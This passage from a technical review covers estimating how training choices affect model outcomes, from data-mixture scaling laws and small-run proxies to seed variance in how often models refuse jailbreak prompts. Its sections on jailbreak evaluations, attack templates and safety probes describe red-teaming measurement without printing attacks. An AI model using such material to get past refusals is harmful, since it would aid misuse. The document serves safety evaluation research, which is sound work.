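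*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on coefficients. Instead of running a sweep, the researchers fitted a law to 52 public models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. In this law, each of eight kinds of data changes how fast the loss falls as the amount of data grows. The median R² on models left out of the fitting was 0.906 across 11 benchmarks.

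They also measured how stable the coefficients were when they left out different models. Across the fitting configurations they tried, this stability was almost unrelated to predictive accuracy (correlation 0.048), so choosing the configuration that predicts best does little to ensure stable coefficients. In the fit they report, the coefficients' standard deviation was about 37% of their size overall. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because any two of the fits shared most of their models. A stable coefficient can also be wrong, for instance if the fitting procedure shrinks it towards zero every time.

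The exponent for data could also vary tenfold with almost no change in R², because larger models tend to be trained on more data. Without a penalty to prevent it, the exponent could even come out negative, implying that more data makes models worse, and the formula would fit equally well. Adding interactions between pairs of data types raised the median R² only from 0.906 to 0.912, but some of the interactions were large, and the original coefficients shrank.

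Hamidieh and colleagues then tested the law by training new models, at two sizes, on the mixtures it predicted would be best and worst for three benchmarks. The best mixture beat the worst in all six cases. This is encouraging, particularly because the coefficients came from other people's models, but the gap between best and worst is the largest change available. Comparisons with a balanced mixture are a harder test. Of the 12, nine went the predicted way, one was a virtual tie and two went the opposite way. For the small model on IFEval, a test of following instructions, the predicted best mixture was 4.3% worse than the balanced one.

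### What a safety metric would need

All of these results concern the loss or scores derived from it, not safety metrics such as the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests. The closest test is by Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small model on mixtures of nine instruction-following tasks. The log-linear law had an average R² of 0.888, ranging from 0.66 to 0.98 across tasks. The linear law for a single round averaged only 0.419 and fit worst on tasks with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.

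A safety metric can follow the log-linear law only if each swap pushes it in the same direction at every mixture. This condition can fail, as in *DataRx* (2026), where raising the share of safety data in fine-tuning sometimes increased the success rate of attacks. The metric would also have to change gradually, with no threshold of the kind named in the title of *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025).

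The law has a floor but no ceiling, so it can predict rates above 100%. Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests, the floor is zero, and the coefficients of two data sources differ by 10. Moving 10 percentage points of the mixture from the source with the lower coefficient to the other raises the predicted rate to 54%, and moving 20 points raises it to 148%. Fitting the log-odds of the rate would avoid impossible values, although the log-odds may not be linear in the shares.

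Another approach is to predict the loss on some relevant text and convert it into a score. If the score is g(L), its slope is g′(L) times the slope of the loss. This works only if models with the same loss behave the same way, however they reached it. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that validation loss does not always align with benchmark accuracy. In the models that Hamidieh and colleagues collected, the rank correlation between loss and task score ranged from −0.39 to −0.72 on five benchmarks. More than half of the models scored zero on HumanEval, a programming test, while their losses continued to improve. A safety metric that is zero for most mixtures would also hide the effect of a swap.

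Rates are also noisy. With 200 test prompts and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about 2 points, and the difference between two models tested on separate prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. A law fitted to a wide range of mixtures could therefore have a high R² and still be too imprecise to estimate the effect of a five-point swap in the mixture.

A developer who wants that effect at one mixture can measure it more directly. Seven groups allow six independent swaps, so one-sided finite differences need seven mixtures, fewer than the ten that DML used. Each mixture may need several training runs because of the noise. The slopes may also change with scale. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) found that the best mixture shifts when a longer run repeats scarce data more often.

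## Choosing training data from small runs: predicting the score and predicting the difference

A mixture law describes what happens when the shares of fixed sources change. Developers also choose between whole data recipes, which can differ in sources, filtering and deduplication as well as proportions. No simple formula covers all these differences, so developers usually train a small model on each candidate recipe and assume that the recipes would rank in the same order for large models. The small run is the surrogate, sometimes with a fitted curve that extends its results to the larger size.

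The developer wants to know how much a change in training would change the outcome. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) define this effect in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* as the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it.

### Two scores for the same forecast

Prediction error measures how close a forecast score is to the real one:

|predicted − actual| / actual

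Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of recipes that the forecast puts in the right order. With predictions ŷ and actual scores y, a pair (A, B) counts as correct if

sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B)

Guessing gives 50%. Either measure can be good while the other is poor, as these invented benchmark scores show:

| Recipe | Actual score | Close forecast | Low forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
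| A | 50 | 51.2 | 30 |
| B | 51 | 51.0 | 31 |
| C | 52 | 50.8 | 33 |
| Average prediction error | | 1.6% | 39% |
| Decision accuracy | | 0% | 100% |

The low forecast resembles a surrogate with a wrong baseline.

Decision accuracy is a weaker test than sensitivity fit because it checks only the sign of each difference, not its size. A forecast of 50, 50.1 and 60 would also score 100%, even though it predicts a tenth of the true difference between A and B and about ten times the true difference between B and C. Decision accuracy also counts every pair equally, so ranking two nearly identical recipes in the wrong order lowers the score as much as ranking a terrible recipe above the best one.

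### DataDecide

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built a large public test of such decisions. They trained models on 25 data recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The recipes include well-known collections of web text and variants made by removing a source, filtering more strictly for quality, or mixing two collections. The team scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, the true winner is the recipe whose billion-parameter models scored higher on average across the three seeds.

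Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, using about 2% of the computation of a billion-parameter run. Some of the roughly 60 errors come from noise in the billion-parameter scores rather than from the small models. On most of the benchmarks, the standard deviation of those scores across seeds was as much as 2 points for some recipes, so which recipe scores higher in a close pair depends partly on the seed.

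Magnusson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of scaling law, fitting each to small models of several sizes and extrapolating to a billion parameters. The basic version first predicts the loss L from the computation C, then converts the loss to accuracy:

L = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

None of the eight methods made better decisions than ranking the recipes at a single small size with the same amount of computation. Yet five of them forecast the scores fairly well, with average errors of about 6%, or 3 percentage points, when fitted to every size below a billion parameters. A 150-million-parameter model's score was just as useful for choosing between recipes, although it isn't meant as a forecast of the larger model's score.

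Errors of 3 points in opposite directions can reverse any pair of recipes less than 6 points apart.

### Crossing curves and noisy extrapolation

If recipe A leads at small sizes but B improves faster, their curves will cross, and a ranking at a small size will give the wrong sign for the difference at sizes beyond the crossing. A scaling law fitted to several sizes can in principle predict the crossing, but extrapolation magnifies the noise in the small runs.

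Suppose a developer trains on both recipes at two sizes, the second using ten times the computation of the first, and wants to know which is better at a hundred times the second. A leads by 2 points at the first size and 1 point at the second. If its lead keeps falling by 1 point with each tenfold increase in computation, B leads by 1 point at the target. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the lead extrapolated along a straight line has a standard deviation of 5.1 points. A developer who extrapolates this way correctly picks B only 58% of the time, and one who ranks the recipes by their scores at the second size picks B 24% of the time.

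But for a pair whose gap is 1 point at every size, ranking at the second size is right 76% of the time, while the line is still right only 58% of the time. If all pairs were of these two kinds, ranking would be right more often than the line unless more than about a third of the pairs crossed.

This may be what happened in DataDecide. Simple ranking worked, so Magnusson and colleagues infer that crossings are fairly rare, although the curves they measured crossed often. They say true crossings are hard to tell from noise.

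*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent estimates of a scaling law, each based on 128 training runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The estimates agree well near the data but diverge quickly beyond it, and they differ widely in E, the loss that remains however large the model gets. Far enough beyond the data, the predicted loss depends on E alone, so picking the recipe with the lowest extrapolated loss can amount to picking the one whose E happened to be underestimated most. Better fitting may help somewhat. The method in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), tested on the DataDecide models, gives more robust estimates, especially on lower-quality benchmarks.

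### Signal and noise

Small runs rank recipes much better on some benchmarks than on others. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) explain much of this variation with two quantities. A benchmark's signal is the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), also divided by the average. If models score between 40 and 50 with an average of 45, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 over its last few checkpoints, the signal is 0.22, the noise is 0.011 and their ratio is 20.

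Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy in the DataDecide models. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it. This makes sense because the chance of ordering two recipes correctly depends on the gap between their scores relative to the noise. A single comparison is right 92% of the time if the gap is twice the standard deviation of each score, but only 64% of the time if the gap is half the standard deviation.

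Heineman and colleagues fitted scaling laws to small models and used them to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks. The forecast error had a correlation of 0.653 with the noise in the large model's final checkpoints. The spread between recipes does not directly affect this error, because the forecast concerns only one model.

A benchmark on which all recipes score about the same is therefore easy to forecast and almost useless for choosing between them. SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, comes close to this:

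| Benchmark | Prediction error | Decision accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoBencher | 0.2% | 89.3% |
| SocialIQA | 0.4% | 55.0% |
| PIQA | 0.5% | 73.3% |
| ARC Easy | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 9.7% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | 38.6% | 46.0% |

The two columns come from different experiments. The errors are for the 13-billion-parameter model, while the decisions use 150-million-parameter models to rank billion-parameter ones. Benchmarks with lower errors tend to give better decisions, but only loosely. The rank correlation between error and decision accuracy is about −0.4 over the 15 individual benchmarks for which Heineman and colleagues list both in their main comparison.

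Changing the metric can improve decision accuracy but worsen prediction error. Heineman and colleagues replaced the count of correct answers with the number of bits per byte a model needs to encode the correct answer, which falls smoothly as the model assigns that answer more probability. On SocialIQA, this raised decision accuracy from 55% to 80% but increased prediction error from 0.4% to 1.9%. Across all 30 benchmarks, it improved decision accuracy on 90% of them and prediction error on 73%.

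That comparison also changes the metric for the large models, so the decision is no longer about which recipe gives more correct answers. Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target and used answer probabilities only for the small models. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks but stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

Developers have started to use these ideas. *Olmo 3* (2025) chose special metrics for small models, evaluated more examples from noisy benchmarks and dropped the noisiest benchmarks. The same ratio should matter for safety metrics, since refusal rates also vary with the seed.

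In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) showed small models a stronger model's worked solutions and recorded how well they predicted each next token. One metric based on these predictions ordered more than 85% of the DataDecide pairs correctly, using models that took about 1/100,000 of the computation of the large ones. Ranking by the small models' benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do equally well. The 85% is probably a little optimistic, because the team picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing the results.

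Patel and colleagues also used such metrics to forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's final benchmark scores from early checkpoints. Their forecasts had roughly half the average error of forecasts based on loss or computation. The metric that was best for ordering recipes was not the best for forecasting scores. A close fit to the early checkpoints also did not guarantee a good forecast. On the HellaSwag benchmark, every method had an R² above 0.9 on the checkpoints used for fitting, but the loss-based forecast of the final accuracy was off by 9 points and the new metric's forecast was off by 0.3.

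### A small change in learning rate can reverse the order

DataDecide trained all models of a given size with the same learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's weights), whatever their data recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this common practice is a mistake, because in a real project one team picks the data and another then tunes the training to suit it. The relevant question is therefore which recipe is best when each is trained with its own best settings.

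One experiment used 125-million-parameter models to compare a public web collection with a version that had more of its repeated text removed. The original collection gave the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with less repetition did better at a slightly higher one, on both loss and benchmarks.

A single training step shows how this can happen. With learning rate η, a step changes the validation loss by approximately

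−η·a + η²·c/2

where a measures how well the training data's gradient agrees with the validation data's, and c measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose recipe A has a = 1 and c = 4, and B has a = 0.9 and c = 2. At η = 0.05 the step lowers the loss by 0.045 with A and 0.0425 with B, so A looks better. At η = 0.2 it lowers the loss by 0.12 with A and 0.14 with B.

Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, where the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the large models separately for each one. The rank correlation between the small and large models' losses was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones for all three types of small model tested. If the scores were normally distributed, these figures would correspond to decision accuracies of about 78% and 88%.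 Choosing the recipe that looked best at the standard learning rate could raise the large model's loss by more than 0.25.

The one-step formula explains the problem better than it explains why the remedy works. In the example, a very low learning rate favours A, but B does better when each recipe uses its own best learning rate, lowering the loss by 0.2025 compared with 0.125 for A. Support for the remedy comes from the experiments and from a theorem about wide random-feature models, which are simple networks where only the last layer learns. The remedy also can't be used to forecast the score, because a model trained so slowly presumably ends with a much higher loss than the model it stands in for.

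### Repetition mismatch

The remedy applies only to training that uses each document once. High-quality text is often scarce, so long training runs repeat it, and the repetition can also reverse the effect of adding more high-quality text.

Zhou and colleagues mixed WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles with 117 million tokens, with a practically unlimited supply of web text. A run of T tokens that takes a share h of them from a source with n tokens goes through that source

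T·h/n

times. Their full run had 3.74 billion tokens, so a 15% share of WikiText meant about five passes through it. A run one-sixteenth as long, with the same mixture, would get through less than a third of the collection.

For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the short run did best on WikiText alone, which it repeated only twice. In the full run, training on WikiText alone would have meant 32 passes, and the best share of WikiText was 15%. The short run therefore gave the wrong sign for the effect of raising WikiText's share above 15%.

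The repair is to shrink the sources along with the run. If a run is one-sixteenth as long, the developer also keeps only one-sixteenth of the documents from each source. The number of passes is then

(T/16)·h / (n/16) = T·h/n

which is the same as in the full run. With this change, the short run's best mixture was within 10 percentage points of the true one, compared with 85 points without it. With PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts, in place of WikiText, the errors were 15 and 70 points.

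The comparison makes the repair look more valuable than it is, because a developer can also extrapolate from more than one short run. When Zhou and colleagues found the best mixture at two run lengths and drew a line through the results, the ordinary method did as well as the repaired one, with an error of 9 points on WikiText. Trying each mixture at both lengths takes about 19% of the tokens of a full run, against 6% for the single repaired run, so the repair saves roughly two-thirds of the tokens. The ordinary method was more accurate for the 1.17-billion-parameter model with three or four run lengths, but it required 44% of a full run's tokens with three and 94% with four.

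The repair also failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. Its best mixture repeated WikiText about 24 times, and the shrunken collection probably had too little distinct text to learn from. With three sources, one short run did not find the best mixture even for a 757-million-parameter model, but two short runs did.

Zhou and colleagues changed only the length of training, but the best mixture can also shift with model size. Dai and Zheng fitted their mixture law to 122-million-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens and used it to choose a mixture for a billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion. That mixture did better than the one that was best at the small scale, and it matched the loss of a mixture chosen by a rival law fitted partly to runs at the target scale.

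In each of these cases, researchers needed larger runs to find out whether the small ones had given the right answer. König and colleagues state the general rule that small-scale experiments alone cannot establish that their results will hold at a larger scale.

### Forecasting a training curve and ordering two runs

Another way to save computation is to start a full-size run and stop early if it looks unpromising. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this judgment, using Tea Leaves, a benchmark of 682 real training runs. A forecaster gets the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicts the rest of the curve. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than repeating the last observed value.

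On loss curves, the best language model had a skill of 0.66, only slightly above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting method that used only the numbers. Neither score shows whether the forecaster can identify a setting's effect. Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by showing models two finished curves and two sets of settings and asking which settings produced which curve. The strongest models were right 82–86% of the time. Matching the curves using the models' own forecasts instead gave results close to chance. The forecasts were good on average but did not reflect the information about the settings' effects that the models could use in the matching task.

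To test ordering, the team trained 72 small models, using every combination of three learning rates, two schedules for lowering the learning rate at the end, and six seeds, each with and without a single code change. The change froze part of the network from step 150, after the first 20% of training, so the early curves contained no information about its effect.

Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right for 46% of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. This prediction tests a sensitivity, and its error of about 16% is impressive.

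It also tests only one sensitivity. All 36 pairs involve the same change, so a model could get every pair right by always predicting that freezing this part of the network does harm. Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time on the 33 pairs that differed in the final learning-rate schedule.

A forecaster's skill was only weakly related to its success at choosing runs. Zhao and colleagues replayed existing sets of runs, using each forecaster's predictions after 20% of training to choose which runs to continue. Across the language models, the correlation between a forecaster's skill and the amount of training it saved was 0.23. One reason is that an error shared by every run in a set lowers the skill score but doesn't change how the runs rank, as with the low forecast in the invented example.

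### Scaling laws for safety probes

All the results so far concern general abilities or loss. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, apply the same approach to a safety tool called a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to flag, for example, harmful requests. Developers train probes on labelled examples and want to know in advance how many they need.

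Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen example of the problem below a randomly chosen harmless one (one minus the AUROC). They trained probes on 20 language models from five families, for six tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and false statements, with between 32 and a million labels. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe with D labels, they fitted

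E(N) = A·N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

The first formula gives the lowest error a probe can reach on that model. The second starts at 0.5, the error from guessing, and falls towards this minimum as the number of labels grows. For one type of probe detecting false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400.

The laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 of the measured value in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest of those smaller models predicted it to within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

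These figures measure how well the laws predict the error, but a safety team deciding whether to buy more labels needs to know how much the error would change. With the constants above and a 4-billion-parameter model, going from 10,000 labels to 20,000 lowers the predicted error by 0.026, from 0.167 to 0.141. If each prediction is within 0.02 of the truth, the true reduction could be anywhere from −0.014 to 0.066. The uncertainty is probably smaller than that, because both predictions use the same floor and any error in it largely cancels.

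Wu and Wei tested the effect of labels only indirectly. They asked whether adding labels or moving to the next larger model would reach a target error with the smaller product of parameters and labels. The laws correctly predicted the better option in 73% of 45 cases, compared with 38% and 44% for two standard scaling laws fitted to the same data. A simple rule that moves to the larger model once the current learning curve flattens was right in 58%.

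The laws give the correct choice only if they get the relative effects of labels and model size roughly right. But the test includes only cases where one option cost at least twice as much as the other, so it could miss fairly large errors in either effect. A direct test would compare the predicted and measured drops in error between neighbouring label counts. It would need no new probes, since Wu and Wei already measured each one at ten label counts.

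## How much of a safety score comes from the seed: 150 models given the same safety training

In AI training, even a measured sensitivity is noisy, because the random seed changes a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. If models trained at two settings differ by 3 percentage points in how often they comply with harmful requests, the difference could come entirely from the seeds.

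In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the seeds matter. They started from 75 of the DataDecide models, each with a billion parameters, covering three pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes. These are base models, trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The researchers gave each base model the same post-training twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, about 111,000 of which concerned safety, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

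Each model then responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, judged whether each response was one. A model's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 responses that are not refusals. The safety metric is the average of this rate over all the prompts.

### How often models fail, and on which prompts

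Chang and colleagues split the variance of the average non-refusal rate into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 points |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 points |

The shares include a correction for the judge's errors, and the standard deviations are in points on the judge's own scale. Randomness in the responses adds only 0.15 points, because each model gave about 64,000 responses.

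About half of the variance therefore comes from the seeds, whose effect no surrogate can predict from the data recipe. A surrogate that predicted every recipe's true average exactly would have an R² of only about 0.5 when tested on single models. If each test value were an average over three pretraining runs, its R² would be about 0.76.

The interval for the data recipe is wide because one recipe, a very strictly filtered web collection, has an average rate of 66%, while the other 24 lie between 46% and 58%. Leaving out that collection lowers the share of the variance due to data recipe to about 28%, if the other two parts stay the same size. The split also depends on the judge. With Qwen3Guard instead, the shares are 23% for the data recipe, 49% for the pretraining run and 28% for the post-training seed.

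The average doesn't show which prompts a model fails on, so Chang and colleagues correlated each model's list of 3,212 non-refusal rates with every other model's list, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

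The order was the same for all 25 data recipes. A new pretraining run considerably changes which prompts succeed, and changing the recipe as well adds little further change.

The data recipe can matter for one measure and barely matter for the other because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. Suppose a model fails on three prompts 10%, 40% and 70% of the time. A second model with rates of 15%, 45% and 75% has a correlation of 1 with the first, although it fails 5 percentage points more often on every prompt. A third model with rates of 40%, 10% and 70% has the same average as the first but a correlation with it of only 0.5.

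The data recipe mostly acts like the 5-point shift, moving many prompts slightly in the same direction. A new pretraining run moves individual prompts much further, by roughly 14 points, but in both directions. If these changes were independent across prompts, they would mostly cancel, and the average over 3,212 prompts would change by only about 0.25 points. The standard deviation of that average between runs is actually 2.7 points, so each run must also shift many prompts in the same direction.

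Part of the difference between runs can be traced to a "refusal direction", a pattern that researchers can often find in a model's internal activity when it refuses. Chang and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt activated this pattern in one model, then imposed the same strengths on a model from another run of the same recipe. This closed about half of the gap between the correlation for two separate runs and the correlation for two models with the same base.

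Attack rankings also often change between runs. Some of the prompts combine 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. The most successful template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with the same base model, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

These findings apply to models given the same safety training. When the team replaced the safety examples with the same number from other public collections, the two versions of the same base model had a correlation of only 0.558. Changing the safety data therefore changed which prompts succeeded more than a new pretraining run did.

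### Comparisons between single models

A researcher who compares two data recipes by training one model on each will often rank them in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues tested this on every pair of recipes, using the average score of each recipe's six models as the true score. Comparisons of single models gave the wrong order 23% of the time. The error rate was 45% for recipes less than 1 point apart and below 1% for recipes at least 8 points apart.

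In the previous section's terms, one full-size model per recipe has a decision accuracy of 77%. Even a surrogate that ordered every pair of recipes correctly would therefore appear wrong almost a quarter of the time if researchers checked it against single models.

Changing only the fine-tuning seed can move a safety score by several points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised this share in every case, so a single run would have shown the right direction. But in the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. That 9-point range across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, some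 of which may come from random sampling of the responses.

Smaller effects were less reliable. With Meta's Llama model, sampling responses at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, raised the average score. But the ranges of scores at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher using one seed could have concluded that it lowered the score.

The error bar usually reported with a benchmark score omits this variation because it accounts only for the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which the variation between training runs was about twice that error bar, though on a benchmark unrelated to safety.

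### How many runs a slope takes

If single runs at a setting have standard deviation σ, the average of n runs has variance σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. Dividing by the distance h between the settings gives the standard error of the slope:

σ√(2/n) / h

With σ = 3 points, one run at each of two settings gives a standard error of 4.2 points on their difference, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points on either side. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2 × 3², or 18, runs per setting. A mixture of seven data groups needs seven settings for one-sided differences, or 126 runs in total.

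Chang and colleagues calculated the standard error of one recipe's average for various designs, in points:

| Pretraining runs | One post-training run on each | Two on each | Four on each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Repeating the post-training helps less than repeating the pretraining, because every model built on one base model shares that pretraining run's deviation. None of these designs reaches a standard error of 1 point. By the same formula, reaching it for a single recipe would take 12 pretraining runs with one post-training run each, and at least eight pretraining runs however many times the post-training is repeated. The difference between two recipes has a standard error 1.4 times as large, so reducing it to 1 point would take 24 pretraining runs per recipe, again with one post-training run each.

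The number of pretraining runs needed also depends on the metric. Getting a standard error of 2 points takes six runs instead of three on harmless prompts, where a refusal counts as a failure.

A pretraining run took about 745 GPU-hours, and a post-training run took about 32, including the evaluation. Comparing two recipes with 24 pretraining and 24 post-training runs per recipe would therefore take about 37,000 GPU-hours, more than three times what the entire study used. Doing about four post-training runs on each base model would take somewhat less compute. Nine pretraining runs with four post-training runs each would bring one recipe's standard error below 1 point for about 7,900 GPU-hours, compared with 9,300 for 12 pretraining runs with one post-training run each.

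Chang and colleagues studied only models from one family, with up to a billion parameters and an average non-refusal rate near 50%. The rate would probably vary by fewer points across seeds in a more capable model that almost always refuses, but the effects a developer wants to measure would be smaller too.

### How far apart to put the settings

The slope estimate divides by the gap h between the settings, so doubling h halves the noise in the slope. Halving the noise without widening the gap would take four times as many runs. But a wider gap also increases the error from curvature, which is approximately h²/24 times the curve's third derivative when the settings are placed evenly around the point of interest.

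Suppose that when s per cent of the post-training examples concern safety, the model complies with 60e^(−s/5) per cent of harmful requests. At s = 5 the rate is 22% and the true slope is −4.41 points for each extra percentage point of safety data. With σ = 3 and 18 runs at each setting, the errors in the slope are:

| Settings compared | Noise | Curvature error | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
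| 4.5% and 5.5% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 4% and 6% | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 3% and 7% | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Setting the derivative of the combined squared error to zero gives the best gap:

h = (24σ / (√n · |f‴|))^(1/3)

Here f‴ is the third derivative of f. In the example, the best gap is about 4.6 percentage points. As n grows, the best gap shrinks slowly and the squared error falls only as n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many runs. *Minimax Efficient Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators Using Black-Box Function Evaluations* (2020) proves that, for a suitable class of functions, no other way of combining noisy runs has a much smaller worst-case error.

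The formula needs σ and f‴, which nobody knows in advance. In *Near-Oracle Robustification of Finite-Difference Stochastic Gradient Estimators via Cheap Pilot Calibration*, Li, Lam and Peng (2026) recommend estimating both roughly from a small pilot and using the remaining runs at the resulting gap. They prove that, with a large enough budget, this is almost as accurate as knowing the best gap. In their simulations of a queue, the pilot method worked well at every arrival rate, while none of three fixed gaps did. The proof is less useful for someone with only 36 training runs, because estimating a third derivative takes at least four settings, and a few runs at each would use up much of the budget.

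A developer choosing between 4% and 6% safety data can directly use the measured difference between the two. They don't need the slope at 5%, so curvature doesn't matter.

### Using the same seed at both settings

Simulation researchers have a standard way to reduce noise in a comparison, called common random numbers. To compare one checkout with two in a simulated shop, they send the same customers, arriving at the same moments, through both versions. Luck then affects both results in much the same way and largely cancels in the difference. If the two results have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

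2σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the number of runs needed per setting falls from 18 to two. The benefit can be greatest when the gap h between settings is small. Under independent randomness, the noise in the estimated slope grows without limit as h shrinks, but under common random numbers it can stay bounded, as *A Min-Max Gradient Search Method for Constrained Simulation Optimization* (2026) shows for its own estimator.

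But sharing random numbers doesn't guarantee that two runs will be highly correlated. In simulations of chemical reactions, the runs can still drift apart, and *A finite difference method for estimating second order parameter sensitivities* (2012) gets less noisy estimates by making the paired runs share reactions as well. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) notes that the only way to measure how much common random numbers help is to repeat the runs without them.

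The obvious equivalent in AI training is to use the same pretraining seed at both settings. Chang and colleagues tested how much a shared seed helps in the most favourable case, where the settings are identical. They pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, then gave both new models the usual post-training.

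On the jailbreak prompts, the average correlation was 0.844 between models from these same-seed runs, 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds, and 0.985 between models with the same base. A shared seed therefore closed only 18% of the gap between models with different seeds and models with the same base. Sharing just the initial weights, or just the data order, had no detectable effect.

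Runs with the same seed diverged because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a test of three such runs, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first step. By the end of pretraining, the runs were about 94% as far apart as runs with different seeds.

Such tiny differences grow because training is unstable at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the copy and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions early in training, but not later. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

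The 0.844 figure describes which prompts a model fails on, and the average failure rate could behave differently. If the average rate follows the same pattern, a shared seed would remove about 18% of the variance due to the pretraining run, or about 11% of the total, which would reduce the runs needed per setting from 24 to about 21. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because changing the data or the learning rate would disturb training far more than rounding does.

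### Branching from one base model

For a setting that affects only post-training, a developer can pretrain once and start both versions from the same base model. Both versions then share the pretraining run's deviation, which cancels in the comparison and leaves only the noise from the post-training seed. Given the variance split, this cuts the noise variance by a factor of (32 + 19)/19, or about 2.7, so nine post-training runs per setting give the same precision as 24 complete runs. If the base model already exists, the comparison takes about 570 GPU-hours instead of 37,000.

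The factor is uncertain because Chang and colleagues could not show that the pretraining run contributes more variance than the post-training seed. If the two contribute equally, the factor is 2.

Sharing the post-training seed too might help further. Chang and colleagues repeated the post-training of 12 models from the same base and seed, changing only how the computer divided up part of the work. The average non-refusal rate always moved by less than 1 point, typically about 0.6, whereas two different post-training seeds typically give rates 3 points apart. So a shared seed does pair runs that start from a trained base model, at least when the settings are the same. This may not hold when the runs differ in their training data, because changing the examples also changes their order.

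Branching can also work for settings that take effect late in pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly pretrained model and trained each on different text for the last 500 million tokens.

Their results also show that using a single base model is risky. After the same fine-tuning, the six branches scored within about a point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability, but they ended up very different after identical further training. A developer who measured the effect of that training on one branch could have been badly wrong about its effect on another.

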